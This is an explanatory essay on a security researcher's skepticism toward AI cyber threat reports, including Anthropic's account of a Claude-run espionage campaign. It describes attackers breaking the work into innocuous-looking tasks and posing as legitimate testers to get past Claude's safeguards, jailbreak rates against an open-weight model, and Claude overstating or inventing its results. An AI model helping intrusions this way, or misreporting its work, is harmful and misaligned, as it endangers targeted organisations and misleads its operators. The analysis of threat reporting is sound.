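# Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade's skepticism of inflated AI cyber threat reporting

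## Who is Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, and what does he expect of a threat report?

Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, known in his field as JAGS, is a researcher at the American security company SentinelOne and has spent more than a decade investigating government hackers. He works in threat intelligence, which identifies attackers, their tools and their methods so that others can defend themselves. He is also one of the three hosts of the podcast *Three Buddy Problem*, where he has often criticized claims that artificial intelligence has transformed what attackers can do.

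Such claims come from security vendors, the press and AI labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The dispute is usually about uplift, meaning how much more an attacker can do with an AI model than with existing tools. Open-weight models intensify the dispute because their developers publish the parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run the models without the developer's controls.

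Guerrero-Saade called himself "a huge OpenAI fanboy" in *A half-dozen Microsoft zero-days, Juniper router backdoors*, a March 2025 episode of Three Buddy Problem. His objections concern evidence rather than AI itself. They draw on his view of what researchers owe their readers, which he set out in conference papers between 2015 and 2018, before AI was the issue.

### Career

Before working in security, Guerrero-Saade did research in philosophical logic and the philosophy of AI, according to *Advisory Board // Juan Andres Guerro-Sade*, a biography from the training company Ringzer0. He then advised the president of Ecuador on cybersecurity and national security. In 2014, according to RSA Conference's *Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade*, he joined the Global Research and Analysis Team at Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company. That team specialized in advanced persistent threats (APTs), which are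 skilled, well-resourced groups, usually tied to a state, that pursue chosen targets over a long time. He later worked at Chronicle, Google's security business, and at Stairwell, a startup he co-founded. At SentinelOne he led SentinelLABS, the company's research group.

Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade works at SentinelOne, where his title changed in 2026 from Executive Director for Intelligence and Security Research (LABScon's 2025 speaker page, *Steps to an Ecology of Cyber*) to Distinguished Fellow and Advisor to the Executive Leadership Team (LABScon's 2026 page, *Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade*, and SentinelLABS' *Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade*). The August 8 podcast notes in Three Buddy Problem's *Episode Archive* mention a promotion but don't give the new title. He also holds a fellowship in threat intelligence at Johns Hopkins University, where he has taught as an adjunct professor. He founded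 LABScon, SentinelOne's research conference, and gave a keynote there in 2026. SentinelOne sells security software, so he too works for a vendor with a stake in how people see AI threats.

His co-hosts are Costin Raiu, a former Kaspersky colleague, and the journalist Ryan Naraine. The show's written notes sometimes include the name of the host who gave an opinion, but more often they summarize the discussion without attribution. An unattributed complaint in the notes is the show's view. Establishing that Guerrero-Saade shares it requires his own words, for instance from a transcript or a signed paper.

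### What a threat report contains

In a threat report, a security company or government agency describes one or more intrusions for defenders. The most practical part is the list of indicators of compromise (IOCs), which are technical traces of an intrusion, such as file hashes or server addresses, that defenders can search for. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and identical files always produce the same one. A hospital that receives the hash of a malicious program can search its own machines for that program. An attacker can evade this search by changing a single byte of the file, which gives it a new hash.

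A sample is the malicious file itself. A second researcher can use it to take the program apart, check that it does what the first researcher described, and write detection rules that catch altered copies. Readers have to trust the description if no sample is available.

Tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) are the way an attacker works, described in enough detail to be recognized again. They tend to outlast file hashes because attackers change their habits more slowly than their files. TTPs reveal more when they are specific. *From IOCs to Group Profiles* (2025), a study of public databases of attacker behavior, starts from the concern that many recorded behaviors are too common to point to a particular group. For example, "the attackers sent a deceptive email and stole passwords" would describe many different groups.

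Details about victims and dates give readers other ways to check a report's account. An organization in the affected sector can compare the timeline with its own logs, and an outside analyst can judge whether the order of events makes sense.

The last part, attribution, is the judgment of who carried out an attack, with the evidence for it and a level of confidence. It depends on all the other parts. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributes attacks in stages. Its analysts first assign what they have seen to a cluster of activity, may later promote the cluster to a temporary group, and only then name it as an established actor. A reader who knows which stage the analysts have reached can judge roughly how far to trust the attribution.

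### The standards in his early papers

In *The ethics and perils of APT research*, presented at the 2015 Virus Bulletin conference, Guerrero-Saade (2016) argued that security researchers had gradually taken on the work of intelligence agencies without noticing. He divided that work into five steps: request, gather, analyze, strategize and deliver. He thought private companies were good at gathering but poor at most of what followed. In their analysis, he wrote, "hypotheses are treated as fact", and they discussed whole countries as if each had one mind and predictable motives. Analysts avoided conclusions that might upset promising customers. Companies either attributed attacks "with comical predictability" or declined to attribute them at all, even when the attackers had admitted responsibility. Sales, marketing and public relations staff decided what to release and to whom.

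Researchers often called malware "nation-state sponsored" if it searched for military files, reasoning that only a government would want them. Guerrero-Saade replied that some thieves steal state secrets to sell them, and that the buyers might be political opponents, contractors, consultants or financial speculators. The kind of document that malware is built to collect is evidence of what the attacker is after, but it doesn't establish who finally receives the documents. The paper is an insider's essay, and its charges about marketing rest more on his experience of the trade than on counted cases, but readers can check this argument without taking his word for it.

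In the paper, Guerrero-Saade regarded many public reports as publicity exercises that could wreck a legitimate spying operation and expose the researchers to retaliation. He described withholding sensitive details as the nearest thing the industry had to strategic thinking, and he expected a more mature market to deliver its findings privately. But he also recognized that the skeptical community of outside researchers cannot test private reports, so some third party has to do it instead. He later wrote on his own site, Epic Turla, in *The Ethics and Perils of APT Research*, that "validation crises" had continued "to this day".

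His next paper dealt with attackers who tamper with evidence. He and his Kaspersky colleague Brian Bartholomew introduced it in Securelist's *Wave your false flags!*, warning that fairly capable groups were already manipulating the traces researchers use for attribution. IT Security Guru's *Threat actors master ‘False Flags’ tactics to deceive victims and security teams* (2016) summarizes the methods, which include false timestamps, misleading fragments of language, borrowed malware and invented groups that claim responsibility.

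One of their cases involves Turla, a group that researchers link to Russia. Many groups build their own malware and guard it closely, so analysts tend to treat a rare program as evidence of who carried out an attack. Turla's operators exploited this habit when defenders had cornered them inside a victim's network, installing a rare piece of Chinese malware that communicated with servers in Beijing. IT Security Guru recounts that while the victim's response team went after the decoy, Turla's operators removed their own tools and erased their tracks.

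An analyst who arrived the next day would have found a real malware sample, its hash, and its connection to an address in Beijing, and could have matched all three to earlier Chinese activity. Every indicator would have been genuine, but the obvious attribution would still have been wrong. The files prove that the Chinese malware was on the machine, but not who put it there. The best clue to that would have been the timeline, because the break-in happened before the malware that seemed to explain it was installed.

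Attackers can also cause this confusion without planting anything. In *Walking in your enemy's shadow*, Guerrero-Saade and Raiu (2017) examined fourth-party collection, in which one spying operation breaks into another and may take its tools as well as its secrets. They asked what happens to research methods when one group uses a toolkit that seemed to belong to another, or releases a suite of tools to the public to hide its own activity among that of other users. Learning from rivals adds to the confusion. According to SecurityWeek's account of the paper, the makers of ProjectSauron, a spying platform, drew on innovations from four other top-tier operations and avoided some of their mistakes.

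Even ordinary commercial software can mislead investigators. The Cipher Brief cites RawDisk, a disk-wiping tool found in both the 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco and the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures. Investigators have mostly blamed Iran for the first and North Korea for the second. Grooten (2017), in *VB2017 paper*, summarized the view of Guerrero-Saade and Raiu that such cases make attribution very complicated but not entirely impossible.

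In *Draw me like one of your French APTs* (2018), Guerrero-Saade complained that researchers sorted attackers into sophisticated and unsophisticated, and that the real question behind the sorting was whether the victim should feel embarrassed. A company that has lost its customers' data would rather have lost it to a formidable attacker. Calling an attacker "sophisticated" can therefore protect the victim's reputation while giving defenders almost no information about how the attacker works.

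He shows the same distrust of tidy labels in conversation. In Three Buddy Problem's *Revisiting the Lamberts, i-Soon indictments, VMware zero-days*, he said that he hated standardized names for hacking groups and had once proposed naming them after food. He explained that people know roughly where a dish comes from, but nothing stops Naraine from cooking Thai food.

By March 2025 he was applying these habits to AI. Microsoft had credited a flaw in its Access database program to unpatched.ai, an anonymous website that advertised automated bug-finding "with the help of AI". When Naraine asked on Three Buddy Problem whether he was impressed, Guerrero-Saade answered that "we're reading a lot into very little". It might well be happening, he said, but "we're not being shown anything". He wanted a blog post or technical paper explaining which models the developers used, what they did with them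 and whether it worked. He thought AI was almost certainly finding some kinds of bugs already. Given the rivalry with China, he was not even sure that he wanted the method published, but he would not consider it demonstrated until it was disclosed.

### Reports that have nothing to do with AI

He and his co-hosts on Three Buddy Problem have demanded evidence from software and security vendors as well as AI labs, which suggests that they aren't prejudiced against the labs. The show's notes for August 17, 2024, in an archive page of Three Buddy Problem, list "the absence of IOCs" in Microsoft's security updates. That was fifteen months before the hosts discussed Anthropic's report of an AI-run spying campaign in *Anthropic Claude Code automating APT hacks, KnownSec leak*. The show's notes for April 2026 make the same complaint about the security vendor Fortinet, and a month later *The disappointing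 death of big-game APT reporting* (2026) criticized Ivanti and Palo Alto for bulletins "without a single IOC".

Guerrero-Saade's own role in this campaign is less certain. In the March 2025 transcript, Naraine, not Guerrero-Saade, protests that Microsoft has again published a bare bulletin with no indicators. Raiu explains that Microsoft shares technical details with security companies through a private program. Guerrero-Saade teases Naraine for being the only person still counting these flaws, and says he avoids the private program's material because of its confidentiality rules. His signed papers are better evidence of his standards than the show's repeated complaints about indicators.

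The Cisco case of September 2025 is an example of that grievance. Attackers broke into Cisco firewalls that many governments and large companies use and installed a bootkit, malware that loads before the operating system and can survive a restart. The notes to Three Buddy Problem's *Cisco firewall zero-days and bootkits in the wild* (2025) call Cisco's handling of the disclosure controversial and point to "the absence of IOCs and samples". Cisco (2025) did publish a detection guide, which explained how to spot suspicious traffic but gave defenders no copy of the malware to study. It also warned that a match was not conclusive evidence of a compromise, and asked customers who suspected one to open a support case. The criticism is fair to Cisco's guide but somewhat harsh on the public record as a whole, since Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had issued its own report on the bootkit,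 which the episode notes link to.

On February 5, 2026, Palo Alto's Unit 42 described a group that had compromised government and critical infrastructure in 37 countries and scouted targets in 155. A week later, Reuters reported in *Palo Alto Chose Not to Tie China to Hacking Campaign* (Satter and Vicens, 2026) that the company had chosen not to link the campaign to China because it feared retaliation. According to a secondhand account by Breached.company, an earlier draft had named China, and two unnamed sources told Reuters that executives had the wording softened.

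Declining to name a country can be a respectable choice. Trend Micro, another security company, forbids its analysts to name countries under any circumstances. One of its researchers defended the policy to Infosecurity Europe as a way to stay out of politics. Readers of a Trend Micro report know they can't infer anything from the absence of a country's name. If the Reuters account is right, Palo Alto's readers had no such warning and could have mistaken a business decision for an analyst's doubt.

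The hosts discussed the affair in Three Buddy Problem's *Palo Alto and the uncomfortable politics of APT attribution* (2026). The notes do not separate Guerrero-Saade's opinion from those of the other hosts. But in his 2015 paper, which closely fits the case, he criticized companies that avoid attribution despite overwhelming proof, and explained that they do so because a government that takes offense can close an entire market to them.

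The third case tests the hosts as much as the people they criticize. In October 2026 they discussed a hack of supermarket refrigerators in France and asked why it looked like sabotage by a state. By November 8, when similar attacks had spread across Europe, the notes in Three Buddy Problem's *Episode Archive* included a segment titled "The IOCs nobody is sharing" and a complaint that no government wanted to name Russia publicly. The objection to unshared indicators is familiar and strong, because other supermarket chains cannot search for traces that nobody has given them. The complaint about Russia is harder to reconcile with it. If the indicators are not public, outsiders have little with which to test a Russian attribution, whether it comes from a government or a podcast. Another segment, titled "Is this Russia?", leaves the question open. By the standard Guerrero-Saade set in 2015, Russian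 responsibility remains a hypothesis until someone publishes the evidence.

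## What did he object to in Anthropic's 2025 report of an AI-run spying campaign?

On November 13, 2025, Anthropic announced that spies had used its AI model, Claude, to break into organizations' networks. Anthropic judged "with high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group, which it named GTG-1002. Guerrero-Saade and his co-hosts discussed the report the next day on Three Buddy Problem. The show criticized Anthropic's "conflicting self-promotion" around the "first AI-orchestrated cyberattack" in its notes to the episode, *Anthropic Claude Code automating APT hacks, KnownSec leak, Chinese buses* (2025).

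No host is named beside that phrase, so it is the show's view. The notes also contain no explanation of what conflicted with what. Guerrero-Saade's own standards are clearer, because he set them out in his signed papers and in his March 2025 remarks on AI bug-finding. Comparing Anthropic's report with those standards shows where he had grounds to object, but not that he made each objection himself.

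### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes activity that the company noticed in mid-September 2025. Anthropic spent ten days mapping it, banning accounts as it found them. The attackers had pursued roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions".

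The attackers had built a software framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. A human operator chose a target, and the framework split the attack into small technical jobs for many copies of Claude, each of which looked harmless by itself. The operators also posed as employees of security firms running legitimate tests, which got them past Claude's safeguards for a while. Humans approved the main steps: moving from scouting to breaking in, using stolen passwords, and choosing which data to take.

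Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It also reported that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by listing passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. The operators had to check everything, and Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### The evidence

The report's thirteen pages contain no file hashes, server addresses or samples of the attackers' code, so a bank that wondered whether it was a target had nothing to search its logs for unless Anthropic had contacted it. Other critics objected to this at once. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes security consultant Kostas T, who complained that Anthropic had advertised its AI without giving defenders a single indicator, and called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Toby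 Murray made the point more gently in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, writing that the best investigation reports usually include hard evidence that other defenders can use to look for the same attack.

Most of the attackers' steps that Anthropic described, such as scanning networks, testing stolen passwords and copying databases, occur in many intrusions. The distinctive part was how the attackers divided the work among copies of Claude and disguised its purpose. Knowing this is useful to another AI lab looking for customers doing the same, but much less useful to a hospital, which sees only the traffic that reaches its own machines.

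The 80 to 90 percent figure was the most widely repeated claim, and reporters soon found experts who doubted it, as in Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025). Readers can't recalculate the figure because Anthropic didn't define the unit. The report applies the percentage to "tactical operations" in one place and puts the human share at 10 to 20 percent of "total effort" in another. Anthropic based the estimate on the operation's tempo, the volume of requests and patterns of activity.

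The report gives two examples that compare Claude's working time with the human's. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data from a database, and the human spent five to twenty minutes on review. If the shortest human times went with the shortest Claude times, and the longest with the longest, the humans account for only about 3 to 5 percent of the total time. The headline figure must therefore either measure something other than time or include work that the examples leave out.

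Speed is weak evidence of autonomy. Anthropic argued that several operations per second proved that the attackers were using an autonomous model rather than chatting with an assistant. A person can't type that fast, but an ordinary scanning program can easily send that many requests without AI. The attackers' framework included such programs, along with custom software that kept track of the attack and moved it from one phase to the next. Dividing the work between humans and AI doesn't clearly account for this conventional automation, which may have done much of the work.

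Anthropic also did not explain how it knew which intrusions had succeeded, writing only that its investigation had "validated" the handful it reported. The company acknowledged that it could see only what happened on Claude, and that Claude had made false claims of success. Its investigators then used Claude extensively to analyze the data. The findings could still be right. Records of an AI agent's work normally include the raw responses from the machines it contacts, which are harder to dismiss than the agent's own summary. Anthropic had also notified affected organizations, some of which may have confirmed the break-ins.

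The report does better than the anonymous website unpatched.ai did on the test Guerrero-Saade applied to that site in March 2025. Anthropic named the tool but not the model version, described the process at some length, and was frank about failures that made its product look unreliable.

### The attribution

The words "high confidence" come from Anthropic's announcement. The full report called GTG-1002 a Chinese state-sponsored group without giving a level of confidence or any evidence. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees* reports that a critic gave the report to Claude and asked whether it contained any proof of Chinese sponsorship. Claude answered that there was "no evidence whatsoever". A chatbot's answer proves little by itself, but the text of the report confirms this one.

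A few details in the report might suggest a state. The targets were the kind that spies favor, the operation was well funded and professionally coordinated, and the attackers seem to have passed their access on to other teams. Guerrero-Saade argued in his 2015 paper that thieves also steal secrets to sell them, which casts doubt on the choice of targets as evidence of a state. Handing over access is as consistent with a sale as with a division of labor inside an intelligence service.

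Anthropic's own argument weakens the other clue, the campaign's scale. The company wrote that the framework let the attackers work on a scale usually associated with states while doing little themselves, and that less experienced groups could now potentially do the same. If so, scale is no longer good evidence that a state is responsible. The choice of Claude is also puzzling, because a Chinese intelligence service that used an American company's model would expose its operations to that company. The service may have accepted the risk to get a better tool.

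Anthropic may well have had strong evidence that it did not publish. An AI lab can often see how customers pay, where they connect from, what language they write in and when they are active. Readers could not tell whether the attribution rested on such details or on the choice of targets. The full report's bare statement about China is therefore open to his 2015 complaint about hypotheses presented as fact, even if the statement is true.

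### The claim of novelty

Anthropic believed the campaign was the first documented cyberattack carried out at scale largely without human intervention, and called it the first documented case of an AI agent gaining access to confirmed high-value targets for spying. Yet it also wrote that the attackers' own development work "focused on integration rather than novel capabilities" and that they relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, which Claude operated and which security testers already use.

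Anthropic had described similar attacks three months earlier. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August, lists a Chinese attacker who used Claude across nearly all the tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attacker behavior, and a criminal who used an AI coding agent for data extortion, which Anthropic called "vibe hacking". Anthropic distinguished GTG-1002 from the extortion case by saying that humans had directed the extortion much more closely. The claim of novelty therefore depends on how autonomous Claude was, and outsiders can't check the percentage Anthropic gave for that.

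The attackers used role-play to get past the safeguards, and Murray pointed out that people had been getting around such controls this way since the first days of ChatGPT.

Other experienced observers thought the report mattered a great deal. The security podcast Risky Business titled its episode *Anthropic's AI APT report is a big deal*. The report can matter even though it showed no new techniques and the attackers' whole achievement may have been "integration". An attacker who can run ordinary break-ins against many targets at once, with a few minutes of human attention for each stage, can do more harm than one who needs a skilled person to carry out each break-in.

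Three Buddy Problem seems to have been open to this possibility. The episode notes that mention self-promotion also list "the future of automated APT attacks" as a subject. An earlier episode, *Salt Typhoon IOCs, Google floats cyber disruption unit, WhatsApp 0-click*, had covered Anthropic's August report, and its notes refer without scorn to "real attacker use of Claude". Guerrero-Saade already thought that AI was finding some software flaws. He shared the other critics' demand for evidence, but his recorded views don't support concluding from the missing evidence that the attack was imaginary or that AI was useless to attackers.

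### Why a lab might publish less

An AI lab sees an attack from an unusual position. A security company called in after a break-in can examine the victim's machines, recover malicious files and trace the intruder's movements. A lab sees accounts, prompts and the output of its model. It may never hold a copy of the malware, and it may not know what the attackers did once they stopped using its service. Anthropic acknowledged this limit twice in the report. (It went on to suggest, on no evidence it cited, that the case probably reflected how attackers used other leading models as well.)

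Another defense of Anthropic is that the attackers used widely available testing programs. Publishing the programs' hashes would have helped very little, because the programs also turn up in legitimate security tests. Server addresses would have been more useful, but attackers can abandon them quickly, and GTG-1002 had two months to do so before the report came out.

Old indicators can still help defenders find past intrusions, however. A company that learns in November which servers the attackers used in September can search its September logs to find out whether it was a victim. This mattered because the campaign's operators had apparently handed access to other teams, so an intruder might still have been inside. Anthropic probably had some of the attackers' server addresses. Claude tested weaknesses by checking whether the target's machine contacted a server that the attackers controlled,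 and an agent running such a test generally needs to know the server's address.

Confidentiality is a stronger reason for silence. Victims may cooperate only if nobody can identify them, and a detailed timeline can reveal who they are even without their names. Anthropic said that it had notified affected organizations and shared information with authorities and industry partners. Guerrero-Saade ought to have some sympathy with this approach, since he expected in 2015 that the industry would move toward private reporting as it matured. But a lab that keeps its evidence private can't expect outsiders to trust its conclusions as much as findings they can test. Anthropic could also have withheld victims' names and still defined its percentage, said which version of the model was used and explained in general terms why it suspected China.

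### The September 2026 report

Ten months later, Anthropic published far more detail in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The report covers operations by suspected state groups, criminals, spyware vendors and others that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It identifies the model families involved as Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus.

The case closest to GTG-1002 is a Russian spying operation that Anthropic called GTG-20006. It targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, with a particular interest in military drones. Anthropic named the group's malware, included a section for indicators of compromise, and described the group's methods in enough detail to recognize them. For example, the attackers compromised at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and used them to reach hotel guests' devices.

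Anthropic also gave reasons for its attribution. One operator spoke Russian and used the handle "JackPoterz", and the methods and choice of targets were consistent with Russian state espionage. Anthropic said its judgment was consistent with public reporting that linked the actor to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a group that Western governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft had published its own account of the hotel Wi-Fi method in July 2026, so readers could compare what Anthropic saw on the attackers' side with what a separate company had found. Agreement between the two doesn't prove that Russia was responsible, especially if Anthropic's analysts had read the earlier reporting first, but Anthropic still gave much more support for this attribution than for the one it made about GTG-1002.

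The same case is relevant to the argument that indicators go stale. GTG-20006 used AI agents to check whether security products could detect its malware and, if so, to alter and rebuild it until the products no longer detected it. A published hash might be useless within hours against such an attacker, and Anthropic warned that "at least in theory" attackers could now adapt faster than defenders. Anthropic still included a section for indicators, which undercuts the idea that a lab has nothing worth publishing.

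The improvement on uplift is smaller. Anthropic defined uplift as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it, and said it would judge this by speed, scale and depth. This is the right comparison, and the 2025 report had no equivalent. But it requires an estimate of what the same attacker would have done without AI, and a list of the ways the attacker used AI doesn't provide one. According to the account of GTG-20006, the group used AI in every phase, from scouting to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Anthropic linked the group to an established and capable service, but the account doesn't show how long the same work would have taken with the group's older methods.

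The difficulty is clearer with GTG-50014, Anthropic's label for suspected affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters. One affiliate used ten rented cloud servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. The search used TruffleHog, an existing scanning program. AI may have helped the affiliate build the system, but a competent programmer could have built one without it. Another affiliate stole more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 companies, in about 34 hours. Anthropic wrote that AI agents did "nearly all of the work", a claim as hard to check as the earlier figure of 80 to 90 percent.

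Anthropic warned that it had picked its most notable and novel cases, and that they were not typical misuse. Such cases can show what some attackers have managed to do, but not how often it happens. Readers could easily miss that warning if they saw only a headline like *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns* (Riley, 2026). A broader sample existed by then. *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (Davison, 2026) describes a study by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team of 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. A sample of that size is better evidence of ordinary misuse than a handful of striking cases, although it leaves out every attacker Anthropic failed to catch.

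In the new report, Anthropic concluded that sophistication had "stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation", which is close to Guerrero-Saade's 2018 complaint about the word "sophisticated". In November 2025, Anthropic had called GTG-1002's campaign "highly sophisticated" in the same sentence in which it attributed the campaign to China.

### What he would want in a report on AI misuse

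In March 2025, Guerrero-Saade asked for a technical account of the models, the method and the results, and the same request applies directly to reports of misuse. For GTG-1002, Anthropic would have had to name the version of Claude and count its failures as well as its successes. Anthropic wrote that Claude "frequently" overstated its findings, but that word doesn't show whether an attacker would have to discard one result in twenty or half of them, which makes a large difference to how useful the tool is.

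His papers add requirements for any threat report. Analysts should present the evidence for an attribution and the other explanations they considered, including the possibility that someone wanted them to blame the wrong country. They should also mark which of their statements are hypotheses. Under that rule, an AI lab would separate what it saw in its own records from what it inferred about the victims' networks, and both from its predictions about other companies' models.

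The third-party check he called for in 2015 would replace public testing when evidence has to stay private. Any authority or industry partner that received information about GTG-1002 could have examined the account records and said publicly, without naming any victims, whether the records supported the attribution and the estimate of Claude's share of the work.

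## How far does marketing shape what companies say about AI threats?

In 2015, Guerrero-Saade complained about the influence of marketing on security companies' threat reports. AI labs now publish threat reports too, and they sell the technology that attackers in those reports use.

### The argument from incentives

An alarming claim about AI can benefit everyone who passes it on. If a lab announces that spies chose its model, customers take that as a sign that the model is good. A security vendor can sell a defense, investors in either company may see their shares rise, and a news outlet gains readers.

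In *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic's marketing*, Jones (2025) made this case the day after Anthropic published its GTG-1002 report. She wrote that in AI marketing, "the more apocalyptic the better". She argued that the spies' use of Claude rather than a Chinese model such as DeepSeek highlighted Anthropic's lead, and that the company's disclosures had strengthened its reputation for openness. She also gave opposing evidence that a lab takes a real risk when it reports misuse of its own product. Research suggests that scandals put customers off, and that vague or repeated disclosures can provoke a backlash, which Anthropic had already faced online.

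A company can profit from alarm without lying. It can pick its most dramatic case, leave out how rarely such cases happen, or issue a warning in the week it launches a product. Readers may then overestimate the threat even if every sentence is accurate.

A motive alone doesn't show that marketing shaped what a company said. An earlier draft, like the one in the Palo Alto case, would be good evidence, although commercial pressure reportedly made that report less alarming. An outside test that found much less than the company had claimed would also count. So would a company's mistakes if they consistently favored its sales, since honest errors should sometimes understate a danger.

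An announcement that benefits a company can still be true. Guerrero-Saade's own recorded statements support the claim that business interests shape what companies publish, but in them he does not go as far as calling AI announcements false. His complaint about unpatched.ai, for example, was that proof was missing. The harsher language about AI labs, such as "self-promotion" in November 2025 and "fear-mongering" in October 2026, comes from unsigned show notes.

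### Venture capital

The *Three Buddy Problem* podcast discussed investors in March 2026, after the security industry's annual RSAC conference in San Francisco. The episode notes on Play Podcasts mention "VCs and the breathless AI hype" and list a segment on "The VC Ponzi Cycle". Another segment covers a "reality check" on AI hype from Haroon Meer, founder of the security company Thinkst. According to the notes, Guerrero-Saade was in San Francisco that week, but none of these opinions are attributed to him.

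A Ponzi scheme pays early investors with money from later ones. Venture capital is similar in that a startup's first backers can show a gain as soon as someone else invests at a higher price, which may happen long before customers know whether the product works. A frightening threat helps the startup attract that investment by making the market for its product look bigger. The comparison is unfair if taken literally, because venture investors know they may lose everything and some startups do build useful defenses. But investors can reward a startup for a persuasive story about AI attacks years before anyone can test its product against one. The notes give no figures on how often this happens.

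Guerrero-Saade was not dismissing the technology. According to Play Podcasts' notes for the following week's episode, "Juanito" (his nickname on the show) argued for AI-generated operating systems "that never run anyone else's code".

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated exploits (programs or techniques that use software flaws to break into systems) on its own. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. The company did not release the model to the public. It gave selected defenders access through a program called Project Glasswing so they could start fixing flaws before attackers had anything similar.

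The hosts discussed the announcement within days. The notes to Three Buddy Problem's *The Claude Mythos, Project Glasswing Shockwave* (2026) list segments called "Parsing the Hype: Is Mythos Really a Step Change?" and "Costin's Take: Is This All a PR Stunt?", so Costin Raiu seems to have raised the question of publicity. Three Buddy Problem also published a second version of the notes, which leaves out Raiu's name and lists "Skepticism of Anthropic narrative" instead.

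The two segments, both with questions as headings, took up just under ten minutes of the more than an hour the hosts spent on Mythos. Much of the rest was about what would follow if the model worked. The hosts discussed whether companies could fix so many flaws, whether AI would end the bounties that companies pay outsiders for finding bugs, and how well Mythos would do without a program's source code. They probably wouldn't have spent so long on these subjects if they had all thought the announcement was empty.

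A month later, Reuters gave a mixed assessment of Mythos in an article that TechCentral republished. In response to the model, officials in several countries had met with banks, and the White House was considering rules for releasing new models. Isaac Evans, the head of the software security company Semgrep, called Mythos "a real technical advance" but said that what experts knew about its use in the field did not justify this response. Someone with early access to Mythos told Reuters that AI had been finding more bugs than researchers could handle "for months if not years". The hard part was checking the bugs, deciding which mattered and fixing them without breaking anything. The same person said that Mythos found more bugs than earlier models and needed less careful instructions, so a less skilled person could now do the work.

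These sources have interests too. Semgrep sells software security, so it might not want customers to think an AI lab has overtaken it. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Mythos independently and judged it "a step up" from earlier leading models, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The advance was therefore more than publicity, although a test of a model can't show how much damage attackers will do with it.

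The decision to withhold Mythos is harder to judge. Reuters concluded that Anthropic's framing had increased both the perceived threat and the company's stature. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus pointed out that Anthropic's valuation jumped after it called the model too dangerous to release, and that two months later it added guardrails and sold access to anyone who could pay. He saw this as a reason to distrust the original warning.

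The sequence also fits Anthropic's explanation that it wanted to give defenders a head start. The company later wrote that Glasswing's members had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. A head start has to end, and guardrails take time to build. Anthropic also gave up two months of public sales. The valuation alone doesn't show whether the company was being cautious or promoting its model, because it might have risen simply when investors learned how capable the model was. Internal records of what Anthropic required before release, and when it set those requirements, would help to settle the question.

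By June, the show's suspicion had moved from the model's abilities to control over access. In the notes to *Mythos, Fable, and Anthropic's Big Trust Problem* (2026), Three Buddy Problem accuses Anthropic of silently downgrading the results its new models gave paying users, and links to a news story that the company had backed down. One segment is titled "Distillation, China & the real motive". Distillation means training a cheaper model on a better one's answers, so a company that restricts its best model also makes it harder to copy. The notes don't state the motive, but the hidden downgrades are a fair reason to trust Anthropic less, because outsiders can't check a restriction they don't know about.

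### Anthropic's post on GLM-5.3

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that the dispute over withholding Mythos no longer mattered much because open-weight models were catching up. In August, the Chinese company Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3. The company's marketing line, quoted in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), was that a world with open attack surfaces "must also have an open shield". Z.ai offered to scan open-source projects for bugs and acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model after publishing the weights.

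Anthropic responded on September 29 with *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, in which Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) argued that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete exploits on its own, but that Z.ai had released it without meaningful safeguards. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. The same techniques never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious actors could do, but acknowledged that defenders could also benefit.

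The show's October 2 episode notes, titled "Why is Anthropic Afraid of GLM 5.3?", call this "fear-mongering". Anthropic had something to gain, since GLM-5.3 competes with its products and Axios reported that the Trump administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open-source models. *when guardrails go wrong*, an essay published by DeepLearning.AI before GLM-5.3 came out, describes a sharp rise in lobbying against open-weight models by companies that sell closed ones. Anthropic's warning about GLM-5.3's safeguards, which compared Claude favorably, suits that campaign.

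But others without Anthropic's stake had reached similar conclusions about the model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work twelve days before Anthropic's post. A software developer had also published a warning about a smaller version. jyn later added a note about Anthropic's post to *a year to fix security*, saying the company had a financial motive to discourage the use of open models but was right anyway.

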